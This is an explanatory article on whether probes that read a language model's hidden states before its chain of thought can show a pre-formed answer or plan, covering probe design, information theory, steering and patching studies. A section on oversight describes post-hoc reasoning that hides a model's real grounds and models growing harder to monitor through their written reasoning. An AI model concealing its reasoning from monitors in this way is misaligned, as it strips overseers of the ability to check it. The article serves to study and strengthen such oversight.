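# Does a probe that outscores direct answering show that a language model has already planned its answer?

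## The question and the accuracies it compares

A large language model can answer many questions either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. Researchers have found that a small classifier, given the model's internal activations from before the reasoning starts, can often predict the model's final answer. Sometimes the classifier seems to score higher than the model does when it must answer immediately. One interpretation is that the model already had the answer, or a plan for reaching it, and then wrote it up as reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports this, and much of the disagreement is about what each accuracy in the comparison measures.

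### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position, using that vector and the ones at earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each.

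After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*. Each pass yields one token, which the software adds to the text before starting the next pass.

Because the stack has a fixed height, a single pass can carry out only so many operations one after another. Writing gets around this. A token from one pass is input to all the passes after it, so the model can put down an intermediate result and pick it up later. (The fixed stack no longer describes every model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that sends hidden states through the same layers repeatedly before a token comes out. The Qwen and Gemma models in the main probe studies are of the ordinary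 kind.)

One question in a task that Xu and colleagues call Parity is whether the number of 7s in 71270777577717 is even or odd. There are nine, so the answer is "odd". Under *direct answering*, the model has to output "odd" or "even" straight after the prompt, with no written reasoning. Under *chain of thought* (CoT), it writes its reasoning first. For this string, Qwen3-32B goes through the digits one at a time, keeping a running count that reaches 8 at the twelfth digit and 9 at the fourteenth. It then lists the positions of all the 7s as a check, gets nine again, and answers "odd".

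Most models will write a chain of thought (CoT) if asked to think step by step. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, mostly by rewarding correct final answers, to train models that reason at length without being asked. Qwen3 writes its reasoning before the answer when its thinking mode is on and answers directly when it is off, so researchers can study both behaviours in one set of weights.

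### What a probe is

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some label from a model's hidden states. The model itself stays unchanged and only the classifier learns. For the count of 7s the procedure would go like this:

1. Generate a few thousand digit strings, half with an even count and half with an odd one. Xu and colleagues used strings of 5 to 100 digits, with up to 4,000 problems for training and 500 for testing.
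2. Run the model on every string and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and position. Then let the model finish reasoning and note its answer.
3. Fit the classifier on the training strings, so that it outputs the noted answer from the saved hidden state.
4. Apply it to the test strings, which played no part in the fitting, and count how often it gets the label right.

The separate test strings are essential because, with 5,120 numbers per hidden state and only a few hundred examples, a classifier can usually find some combination of those numbers that fits its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

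The classifier can be very simple. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took 500 training questions with two possible answers (for instance, whether a sentence about sport is plausible) and computed just two averages at each layer. One was the mean hidden state over questions where the model ended up answering yes, μ(yes); the other was the mean over questions where it answered no, μ(no). Their difference,

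w = μ(yes) − μ(no),

is a direction in the space of hidden states. For each of 500 test questions they then took the new hidden state h and computed the cosine of the angle between h and w. The higher the cosine, the more strongly the probe favours yes. The same recipe works for "odd" and "even".

Cox and colleagues read the hidden state at the colon that ends the phrase "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model's reasoning starts. Xu and colleagues also read the first few tokens of the reasoning. An *early probe* is a probe that predicts the final answer from either place.

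A probe's score also depends on whether its target is the model's own answer (an *own-answer target*) or the correct answer (a *correct-answer target*). Suppose the number of 7s is odd, but the model counts eight and answers "even". A probe with an own-answer target should then output "even", while one with a correct-answer target should output "odd". Both studies trained their probes on the model's own answers. The two targets agree only where the model is right, so the weaker the model is at a task, the more it matters which target a score refers to.

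### The four accuracies

Four figures enter the comparison, and they differ in what the answerer has to work with.

| Figure | What gives the answer | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | A coin, or one fixed answer every time | At most, which answer is more common |
| Direct answering | The model, without written reasoning | The prompt |
| Early probe | The classifier | One hidden state, plus everything it learned from labelled training examples |
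| Full reasoning | The model, after its CoT | The prompt and all the text it has written |

Guessing gives 50% on Parity because the strings divide evenly between the two answers. If 70% of them had an odd count, a program that always output "odd" would score 70% without reading the digits, and a probe that scored 72% would be little better than that program. On the balanced task, Xu and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy for Qwen3-32B when it answered directly and 80.9% after it reasoned. The early probe scored near chance.

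The *probe-direct gap* is the early probe's accuracy minus direct-answer accuracy, measured on the same questions and against the same target. If a probe gets 70% of the questions right and the model gets 60% when answering directly, the gap is 10 percentage points. The argument for a hidden plan starts from a positive gap.

### From a gap to a plan

Set out as numbered premises, the inference runs:

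1. An early probe predicts the model's final answer before the model has written any reasoning.
2. It does so more accurately than the model answers directly.
3. So the hidden state holds more about the answer than direct answering reveals.
4. So the model had already formed the answer, or a plan for reaching it.

Premises 1 and 2 are observations, while 3 and 4 are inferences that go beyond them, and each of the four can fail separately. The word "plan" in premise 4 is vague enough to fit almost any result, so we should first settle what would count as a pre-formed plan.

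Premise 1 depends on what a probe's accuracy measures. The probe may have picked up the answer itself, or only a feature of the question that tends to go with that answer. Premise 2 likewise depends on what direct-answer accuracy measures, and it also requires both accuracies to be on the same scale. Instead of accuracy, many probe studies report an AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but an AUC of 0.8 does not mean that the probe gets 80% of questions right.

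Comparing early probes with full reasoning bears on premise 3 because it shows how much of the eventual answer a classifier can read at the start. To test premise 4, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether it uses the information the probe reads. They can use *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation, or *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. With those results, researchers can say what a gap between probe and direct-answer accuracy supports.

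### Where researchers stand

Cox and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. They call this the "pre-committed answer". Their case does not need premise 2. They first check whether the answer stays the same when an ellipsis replaces the CoT, then use a probe to predict the answer beforehand. Finally, they steer the model along the probe's direction, which often flips the answer.

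Xu and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. They describe a "myopic horizon", in which the early hidden states contain at most a rough hint of the answer. Their early probe scored below direct answering on almost every task, so premise 2 fails in their study.

In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) asks more broadly what reasoning in a language model consists of. "Latent" here means carried by hidden states. Wang separates three things that tend to change together whenever a model gets room to reason: the meaning of the written text, the path of hidden states that carries intermediate results, and the amount of sequential computation. Each has a corresponding hypothesis. Under H2, the reasoning happens mainly in the text. Under H1, it happens mainly in the hidden states, and the text is a partial report that can sometimes influence them.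 Under H0, most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

Counting 7s could help distinguish the hypotheses. If H2 is right, editing the written tally from 8 to 7 just before the final digit should flip the answer to "even", and meaningless tokens of the same length should not work in place of the tally. If H0 is right, those tokens should work nearly as well as the tally. If H1 is right, altering the hidden states that carry the count should flip the answer even when the visible text stays the same.

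Wang finds evidence for all three hypotheses. H2 is well supported in systems that make the answer depend on a written trace, for example by passing it to a solver program. Experiments with filler tokens support H0, since meaningless strings preserve much of the gain from reasoning on some tasks. For H1, Wang cites probes whose readings match the facts of a prompt when the model's output does not, and work in which steering a small number of internal features improved reasoning without any CoT prompt. Extra computation alone does not explain why those particular features matter.

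Wang concludes that H1 is the best "default working hypothesis", with exceptions for some tasks, which is a much milder claim than the paper's title. Wang would drop this default if experiments with equal computation repeatedly showed that editing the text changes answers more than editing hidden states does, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains. Wang concedes that few existing studies hold computation equal, so the conclusion rests on weighing mixed evidence. Wang gives the most weight to interventions with matched computation and treats results that rest on a probe alone as suggestive.

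Premise 4 does not follow from H1, because H1 concerns where the reasoning happens rather than when. A model could keep its count of 7s in hidden states, update it with every digit it writes out, and still have no answer when the reasoning begins. A high score from an early probe would be evidence against H2, because Wang's standard for H2 requires, among other things, that commitment to an answer develop in step with the written text. A low score would not refute H1.

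### Why it matters for oversight

People who oversee AI systems often read the written reasoning, or have a second model read it, to catch a system that is about to do something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say that models that "think" in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, but warn that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. If a model settles its answer before writing its reasoning, the reasoning is a weaker guide, because it may justify a choice that the model made on grounds the text doesn't mention.

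Recent statements from developers and testers suggest that the method is also becoming somewhat less effective for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor and that auditors need techniques beyond reading the CoT, although preserving the method remains a core goal of the company's research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

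The most direct statement from a developer is in OpenAI's November 2026 paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It tracks two proxies for monitorability, a model's capability without a CoT and its ability to control what its CoT contains. The first was higher in base models that predict text better and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT" as they scale.

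The first of those measures is close to direct-answer accuracy, so direct-answer accuracy matters to overseers even without a probe. But it doesn't measure whether the model has already committed to an answer, because a model that could have answered directly may still work through the question from scratch in its written reasoning and reach a different answer.

How much a reader of the CoT could miss also depends on the task. Wang notes that written reasoning is most useful for monitoring when the harmful behaviour needs explicit step-by-step computation. If a model cannot find the parity of a long string without writing out a count, and its answer depends on that count, then the CoT shows part of the computation that produced the answer. If the model could have answered in a single forward pass, the reader can be much less sure that the CoT shows this.

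## What would count as a pre-formed plan

The claim that a model "had already formed the answer, or a plan for reaching it" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Suppose an early probe on Parity predicted the model's final answer 80% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. (The real probe scored near chance.) People could take that result as evidence for at least five claims, each of which would need its own test.

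### Five senses of early predictability

1. The answer is *guessable*. Some feature of the question tends to go with one answer, so anyone with the question and enough past examples could guess it. If longer strings had an odd count more often, a probe could reach 80% by picking up the length of the string. The test is to train a second classifier on the text of the questions, without any hidden states. If that also gets 80%, the probe's score gives no information about the model.
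2. The model *leans* towards an answer. Its hidden state favours "odd" over "even", for good reasons or bad ones, and the model may still end up elsewhere. Here the strings to look at are those on which the model finishes with the wrong answer. A probe that picks up the model's leaning should output that same wrong answer more often than the text-only classifier does.
3. The model has *computed* the answer. The hidden state holds the result of the operation that the question asks for, in this case a count of 7s or at least its parity. Changing a single 7 to an 8 reverses the correct answer and leaves almost everything else about the string alone. The probe's output should therefore flip with each such change, on string after string.
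4. The model is *committed*. It would give the same answer even if its reasoning went differently. To test this, researchers have to make the reasoning go differently, for instance by changing the written tally from nine to eight, and see whether the model still answers "odd".
5. The model has a *route*. Its hidden state represents steps that it is going to take, and this representation guides what it writes. For Parity, the steps might be to go through the digits from left to right, keep a count, and list the positions as a check. The test is to alter the representation before the first word and see whether the model then sets about the problem in another way, say by crossing out 7s in pairs.

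A model that has computed an answer will normally lean towards it. Otherwise, computing an answer, leaning towards one and planning the steps to reach one can easily occur separately. A model could be committed to a bad guess, or have planned its steps without having computed the answer they lead to.

A final-answer probe is relevant to the first three senses at most. Its label for each question is the answer from the one run that took place, whereas commitment concerns runs that did not take place. If the early reading matches the final answer on 95 out of 100 questions, the model may have already settled on its answers, with the reasoning having no effect on them. Or it could have had a quick answer, worked each problem out afresh, and got the same result because both methods are reliable. The probe scores 95% in both cases. The label "odd" also includes none of the steps in a route, so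 two runs that count the 7s by entirely different methods get the same label.

The score alone also doesn't separate the first three. On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues found a rough early hint, which they attributed to pattern matching, but it could be a leaning or just something guessable from the question.

### Hard cases

A teacher asks a student whether 391 is prime. The student guesses that it isn't, because most numbers of that size are not, and then tries small primes in turn until she finds that 17 × 23 = 391. Her guess correctly predicted her final answer. The teacher then asks about 397. The student makes the same guess, but this time no prime up to 19 divides the number, so she answers "prime". Both times she leaned towards an answer before working it out, but was not committed to it. On a test made up mostly of composite numbers, her guesses would still predict her final answers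 very well, and only questions like the second would show that the working mattered.

Trivia questions raise a different problem, because a model can have the answer early without having any steps to plan. A model that has memorised the capital of Australia can produce "Canberra" in a single forward pass. If a prompt makes it write a paragraph about Sydney and Melbourne first, an early probe may well predict the answer, because the model had it before writing the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes a similar point with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did not influence the wording that led up to "Austin".

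On Parity, a model can have a plan before it has an answer. Qwen3-32B may well have a procedure for counting digits from the moment it reads the question, but no result until it finishes counting. An early probe for the final answer would then score at chance and fail to detect the plan. Or the model may have no plan at all and just write whichever step fits the text so far. A low score is therefore evidence against an early answer but not against an early plan.

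Finally, a model can form an answer early and still change it later. Cox and colleagues found that on one task, false reasoning changed the answer more than half the time, though removing the reasoning rarely did. They treat whether the answer forms before the CoT and whether something can override it later as separate questions. So their "pre-committed answer" is weaker than commitment as defined above.

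### Predicting attributes of the whole response

Probes can predict things other than the answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six attributes of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models plan internally before the chain of thought appears.

| Attribute | What the model had to do | What the probe had to predict | Guessing |
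|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps | – |
| Character choice | Write a story with an animal in it | Which of four animals | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain, then pick an option | Which of five options | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the answer was correct | 50% |
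| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a stance | Whether the stance matched the facts | 50% |

The main experiments used four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus the base version of each. Dong and colleagues trained each probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, on 60% of the data, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They tried eleven hidden-layer sizes on every layer of the model and reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. The probes beat guessing on all four classification tasks. For the two numerical targets, predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models.

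Dong and colleagues define planning as encoding a long-term attribute that the very next token does not reveal. Their example of a false positive is a model that has to answer a yes-or-no question in the language of the question. A probe could separate "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no" just by detecting French. To avoid such cases, they asked models to explain before choosing an option, and they threw out stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

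Dong and colleagues also found that probes trained on one dataset stayed above chance on another, for example across two collections of short stories. Within each model family, larger models gave higher scores. The readings also changed from layer to layer, and the chosen animal and the chosen option were easiest to read in the later layers. Dong and colleagues take these results to mean that the model computes the information and that the probes are not just exploiting simple correlations in the input, so these models do plan by their definition.

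The definition is weak, though. It rules out shortcuts based on the first word of the response but not those based on the question. A request for an essay gets a longer response than a request for a date, and a story that opens in a forest is more likely to feature a fox than one that opens on a boat. Regularities like these carry over across datasets, and a model may need many layers to extract them. So the length and animal results could reflect guessability, or a leaning that the question induces.

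"Answer confidence" is an odd thing to call a plan, because its label records whether the model's answer matched the key, and a model doesn't plan to get a question wrong. A probe that predicts errors in advance is probably detecting how hard or unfamiliar the question is. That could help catch mistakes, as Dong and colleagues suggest, but it wouldn't show that the model had planned what to write. The same objection applies to factual consistency.

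The multiple-choice task comes closest to supporting the inference that the model has a hidden answer. It used CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, collections of everyday questions that a model can often answer without working through steps. A good probe score on these questions is evidence that the model already leans toward an answer and has perhaps computed it, as in the example of the capital of Australia.

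None of the six targets is a route. The reasoning-steps probe comes nearest, but it predicts only the number of steps. The experiments can't show commitment either, because Dong and colleagues altered neither the reasoning nor the hidden states, and they list such interventions as future work. When they applied probes partway through responses, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. A model can attend to earlier positions, so the information doesn't have to stay readable at every token. The dip therefore may not mean that early plans fade.

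Dong and colleagues found a gap resembling the probe-direct gap when they asked the models, in separate runs, to predict attributes of their own responses, such as the length in tokens or the animal. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse. Chat models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode more planning information than the models can explicitly access.

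A probe could outscore direct answering without reading a hidden plan, because it has learned from many past responses of known length. Similarly, a colleague who has read hundreds of someone's emails could make a good estimate of the next one's length from the subject line, while the writer's own guess may be well off. The model has at most a few such examples when asked how many tokens its answer will have. Its estimate also comes from a different prompt, and therefore from different hidden states than the ones the probe was trained on.

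### When the goal shapes the text

Hanna and Ameisen think that the word "planning" should require more than this. A model that always outputs the same token would pass a decoding test, and so would one that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, since a probe could predict many of their future tokens. Neither task calls for a plan. They propose two conditions, both causal. Given an input of *n* tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept *t* that

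- causes the model to output *t* at a later position *n* + *k*, with *k* > 1 (forward planning), and
- causes the model to write a context that leads up to *t* and fits it (backward planning).

They repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment to see whether the animals meet the first condition. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original experiment, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines how often the probe is right when it names an animal with the share of that animal's cases it finds. Random guessing would give about 0.25 at most.) Scores on the Qwen3 models ranged from near 0.6 to below 0.5.

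The next test, activation patching, replaced the hidden states at each prompt's last token, at all layers, with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states determined the animal, the model should have written the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and most of the time the animal didn't change. The information the probe could read at that position therefore mostly didn't determine the choice.

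Patching replaced only the last token, so a representation elsewhere in the prompt could have kept the original animal in place. Hanna and Ameisen note that several features may be involved, and that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models. Still, they also doubt that the second condition holds. In one of their examples, the model describes an animal as small and curious before calling it a fox. Many animals are small and curious, so nothing in the lead-up suggests that the model was preparing for a fox.

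They also give an example of a positive result. The input "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They used an auxiliary network to split the model's activations into *features*, components that each tend to respond to one concept. In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". Setting features of this kind to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases it had gotten wrong. Boosting random features did not help. The effect appeared almost only for "an"; "a" is the more common article, and the model mostly outputs it without help. A similar experiment with Spanish articles largely failed.

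The route here is only one word long, but it still counts because the planned noun changes that word. A model can have the answer even if the answer doesn't affect the words before it. On a companion task about how many dogs remain after some have left, the smaller Qwen3 models could supply the right number and still write "there are 1 dog".

Other researchers define planning in a similar way. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if it meets a forward and a backward condition, much like those of Hanna and Ameisen. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from "causally active planning sites", which only patching can establish. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model produces each token without working toward a goal. On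 a benchmark of programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between the two within a single task, sometimes from one token to the next. So there may be no general answer to whether a model plans, even for one model on one problem.

### Planning how much to reason

The best evidence for a plan that exists before the reasoning starts concerns the length of the reasoning. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that reason at length before answering, most of them Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They fitted a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. On competition maths problems, the predictions correlated with the true lengths at 0.84 for one model and above 0.8 across models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A correlation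 of 0.84 means the predictions account for about 70% of the variation in length.

Sheng and colleagues also used the hidden states to steer the models. The problems come in five levels of difficulty, and for each level from 2 to 5 they subtracted the mean hidden state of level 1 from that level's mean, much as Cox and colleagues did with yes and no answers. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 at the best layer, and they were longer for harder problems. Sheng and colleagues averaged them into one vector r and replaced each hidden state h with h + λr, for values of λ between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative values generally shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. Modest positive values sometimes raised accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B went from 61.3% to 67.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, although gains on an easier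 benchmark were below one percentage point.

This is stronger evidence than Dong and colleagues had, because changing the hidden states changed the behaviour. The regression also predicted longer reasoning for general questions that the researchers had altered to provoke needlessly long reasoning, so it tracks more than the difficulty of maths problems. These results suggest that, before they start, these models represent something that correlates with how long they will reason, and that the same direction in the hidden states affects that length.

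It is less clear whether the model plans the length in advance. Sheng and colleagues built the vector from easy and hard problems, so it most directly captures difficulty. They also steered at every position throughout the reasoning, which shows that the direction matters while the model is writing, but not that the value at the opening marker fixed the length. Showing that would require changing the hidden state only at that marker.

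The steering is also imprecise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the strongest negative setting cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning from 5,881 tokens to 266, and accuracy fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the intervention probably did more damage than shortening the reasoning. On the same questions, the strongest positive setting also shortened reasoning, taking R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 6,366 tokens to 5,137.

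Steering in the negative direction makes the model more likely to stop reasoning, partly by raising the score of the marker that closes the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues argue that this higher score is a result of the plan but not the whole plan, because multiplying the marker's score directly gave erratic results. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, doubling the score reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 56.2% and made the model write very long answers after the reasoning had ended. The researchers add that positive steering raises the scores of words such as "Wait", which often introduce second thoughts. But the reported increases for "Wait" are below one ten-millionth, so small that they are hard to treat as evidence.

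These results fit best with part of the last of the five senses. A representation of effort influences what the model writes, as a route would, but it contains no steps. It also has no bearing on whether the model leans towards an answer, has computed one or is committed to one. Suppose the model has to decide whether the number of 7s in a string of digits is odd. A string of 100 digits takes longer to count through than a string of 14, so a probe could predict the length of the reasoning (which Xu and colleagues also probed for, along with upcoming tokens) from the size of the string. The same hidden state could contain no information about whether the number of 7s is odd.

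## What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's accuracy measures how well one kind of classifier, with a given amount of training, can extract the answer from a model's hidden state. When a probe predicts answers well, people often say that the state "contains" the answer, but by the standard definition of information, almost any hidden state computed from a question contains the answer to it, whether or not the model has worked anything out.

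### The answer is already in the question

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a string of digits is as likely to have an odd number of 7s as an even number, someone who hasn't seen the string is one bit short of the answer Y:

H(Y) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

The mutual information between Y and an observation X is the amount by which seeing X reduces that uncertainty:

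I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

If X is the string itself, H(Y | X) is zero, because the digits determine the correct answer. The string therefore contains the whole bit of information about Y. Finding the answer still requires counting the 7s, but Shannon's definition doesn't account for this work, as if the observer had unlimited time and computing power.

A model computes its hidden states from the question, so they can't hold more information about the correct answer than the question does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where X is the question, g(X) the hidden states and Y the correct answer. If the computation preserves the question, the hidden states hold exactly as much information as the question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to cast doubt on probing as a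 whole. They worked with BERT, an earlier language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and assumed that it never produces the same vector twice. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

An early probe reads only one vector, usually at the last token of the prompt, but that vector normally preserves the question. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard language models with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last token, and that training by gradient descent doesn't change this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and never found two prompts with the same vector. The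 theorem has exceptions, such as models that store their numbers in a coarsely rounded form. It also doesn't provide a practical way to recover the question from the last vector, because their recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last one to future work.

The theorem also covers untrained networks. The hidden states of a network with random weights therefore contain the parity of every digit string in Shannon's sense, although the network has not counted anything. The same applies when the probe's target is the model's own answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, the question determines the model's final answer, so the state at the end of the prompt contains that answer in Shannon's sense, even if the model needs a thousand tokens of reasoning to reach it. Premise 3 of the argument for a hidden plan, that the hidden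 state holds more about the answer than direct answering reveals, is therefore almost always true in this sense, but in this sense it does not support premise 4.

### Usable information

A more useful definition has to take account of what the observer can compute, as the one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does. (This is a different group from Xu, Yu and colleagues, who studied Parity.) The paper gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The coded messages are as informative about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones to Shannon's unlimited observer, but the decoded ones are much more useful to anyone with limited computing power.

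They start from a set V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, for instance all linear classifiers. A predictor f that has seen x assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in the set,

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

and the *V-information* from X to Y is the reduction in that penalty compared with having no observation (∅):

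I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

A two-digit version of Parity shows how this differs from Shannon's measure. Let a be 1 if the first digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second digit. Suppose the four combinations of a and b are equally likely.

| String | a | b | a × b | Number of 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Odd |
| 71 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Odd |
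| 77 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Even |

Let V be the linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and turn it into a probability. Given only a and b, the best of them outputs 50% for every string. (A linear classifier can get three of the four strings right, but the penalty for the fourth outweighs the gain.) One bit of uncertainty remains, so the V-information is zero. If the model has also computed the product a × b, the weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals the parity, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four strings. A linear classifier can then get every string right with near certainty, so the V-information rises to one bit, while the Shannon information is one bit in both cases.

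Computation can create usable information, although it can't create Shannon information. High V-information for a simple class of probes is therefore some evidence that processing has made the answer easier to extract. The amount always depends on V, the set of predictors the probe may use. When the possible answers are equally likely, adding predictors to V can raise V-information but not lower it, and if V includes every possible function, V-information equals Shannon information.

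For a single question, the corresponding quantity is the log of the probability that the predictor gives the true answer, minus the log of the probability it gives that answer without any observation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this can be negative. For example, if two answers are equally likely, a probe might always give 80% to its preferred answer and be right 80% of the time. Each right answer then adds log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.68 bits and each wrong one subtracts 1.32 bits, for an average of 0.28. If that probe is the best predictor in V, its 80% accuracy corresponds to just over a quarter of the 1 bit available.

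### How much of the work the probe does

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate mutual information, because a weaker one will miss some of it. This advice is dangerous when the question is what a model has computed, since a powerful probe can do the remaining computation itself.

Suppose that Qwen3-32B has read a string and that the string contains between 0 and 10 7s. There are several kinds of probe that we could train to say whether the number is odd. The simplest is Cox and colleagues' difference of means, which uses only the two group averages. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the hidden state. It can therefore cancel out disturbances, such as a shift in the state caused by the length of the string, which a difference of means can't. A nonlinear adapter is a small neural network that can combine the numbers in more complicated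 ways before it answers. How well each performs depends on what the state makes easy to read:

| What is easy to read in the state | Difference of means | Linear probe | Nonlinear adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parity | High | High | High |
| The number of 7s, but not its parity | Chance | Slightly above chance | High |
| The digits, but not the number of 7s | Chance | Near chance | Depends on its size and training |

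In the middle row, the state's value along some direction increases with the number of 7s. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even numbers from 0 to 10 both average 5, so if the counts within each group are equally common, the difference of means detects nothing. A linear probe can only split the counts at one point, say between 9 and 10, and gets at most 58% right. The adapter can learn to output "odd" at 1, "even" at 2, and so on. It would score 100%, even though the model had only counted the 7s and the adapter had worked out whether the count was odd or even.

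A low score is more informative when the probe is flexible. Xu, Yu and colleagues used a nonlinear adapter, so its near-chance result on Parity is stronger evidence against an early answer than a chance-level result from a difference-of-means probe would be. The result is still not proof, because parity is difficult for a neural network to learn from a few thousand examples.

Even a linear probe can learn something that the model has never computed. Say a researcher calls a digit string "blue" if its first digit is larger than its last, and labels 4,000 strings by this rule without telling the model. If both digits are easy to read in the hidden state, a linear probe can learn to subtract one from the other and classify new strings almost perfectly. If asked directly whether a string is blue, the model could only guess. The probe-direct gap would be close to 50 percentage points because the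 probe learned the rule from the labels, not because the model had worked out which strings are blue.

Testing on held-out strings rules out memorisation of the training examples, but it doesn't help here because the probe has learned a rule that also works on new strings. With an own-answer target, the probe can learn the model's habits from the labels in the same way. If Qwen3-32B tended to answer "even" for long strings, the probe could learn to predict "even" from length, whether or not the state favoured any answer.

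Cox and colleagues and Xu, Yu and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, and Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used about 10,000 per dataset. A model that answers directly typically gets no labelled questions, and whether it should get the same training is a question about the baseline. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that estimates of V-information become more reliable with more examples and less reliable with a more complex V. A probe's accuracy could therefore rise from 65% to 75% just because the researchers labelled more questions, with no change in the model.

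### Control tasks and why they don't fit here

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, long before anyone probed chains of thought. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and asked whether a probe's accuracy reflected the vectors or whether the probe had just learned the task. To find out, they created a second task in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A word kept its tag everywhere, so "run" might always be tag 17. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising which word has which tag.

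They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task. But the neural network learns arbitrary tags so well that its 97.3% accuracy gives little information about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high selectivity, which in their experiments were mostly the simpler ones.

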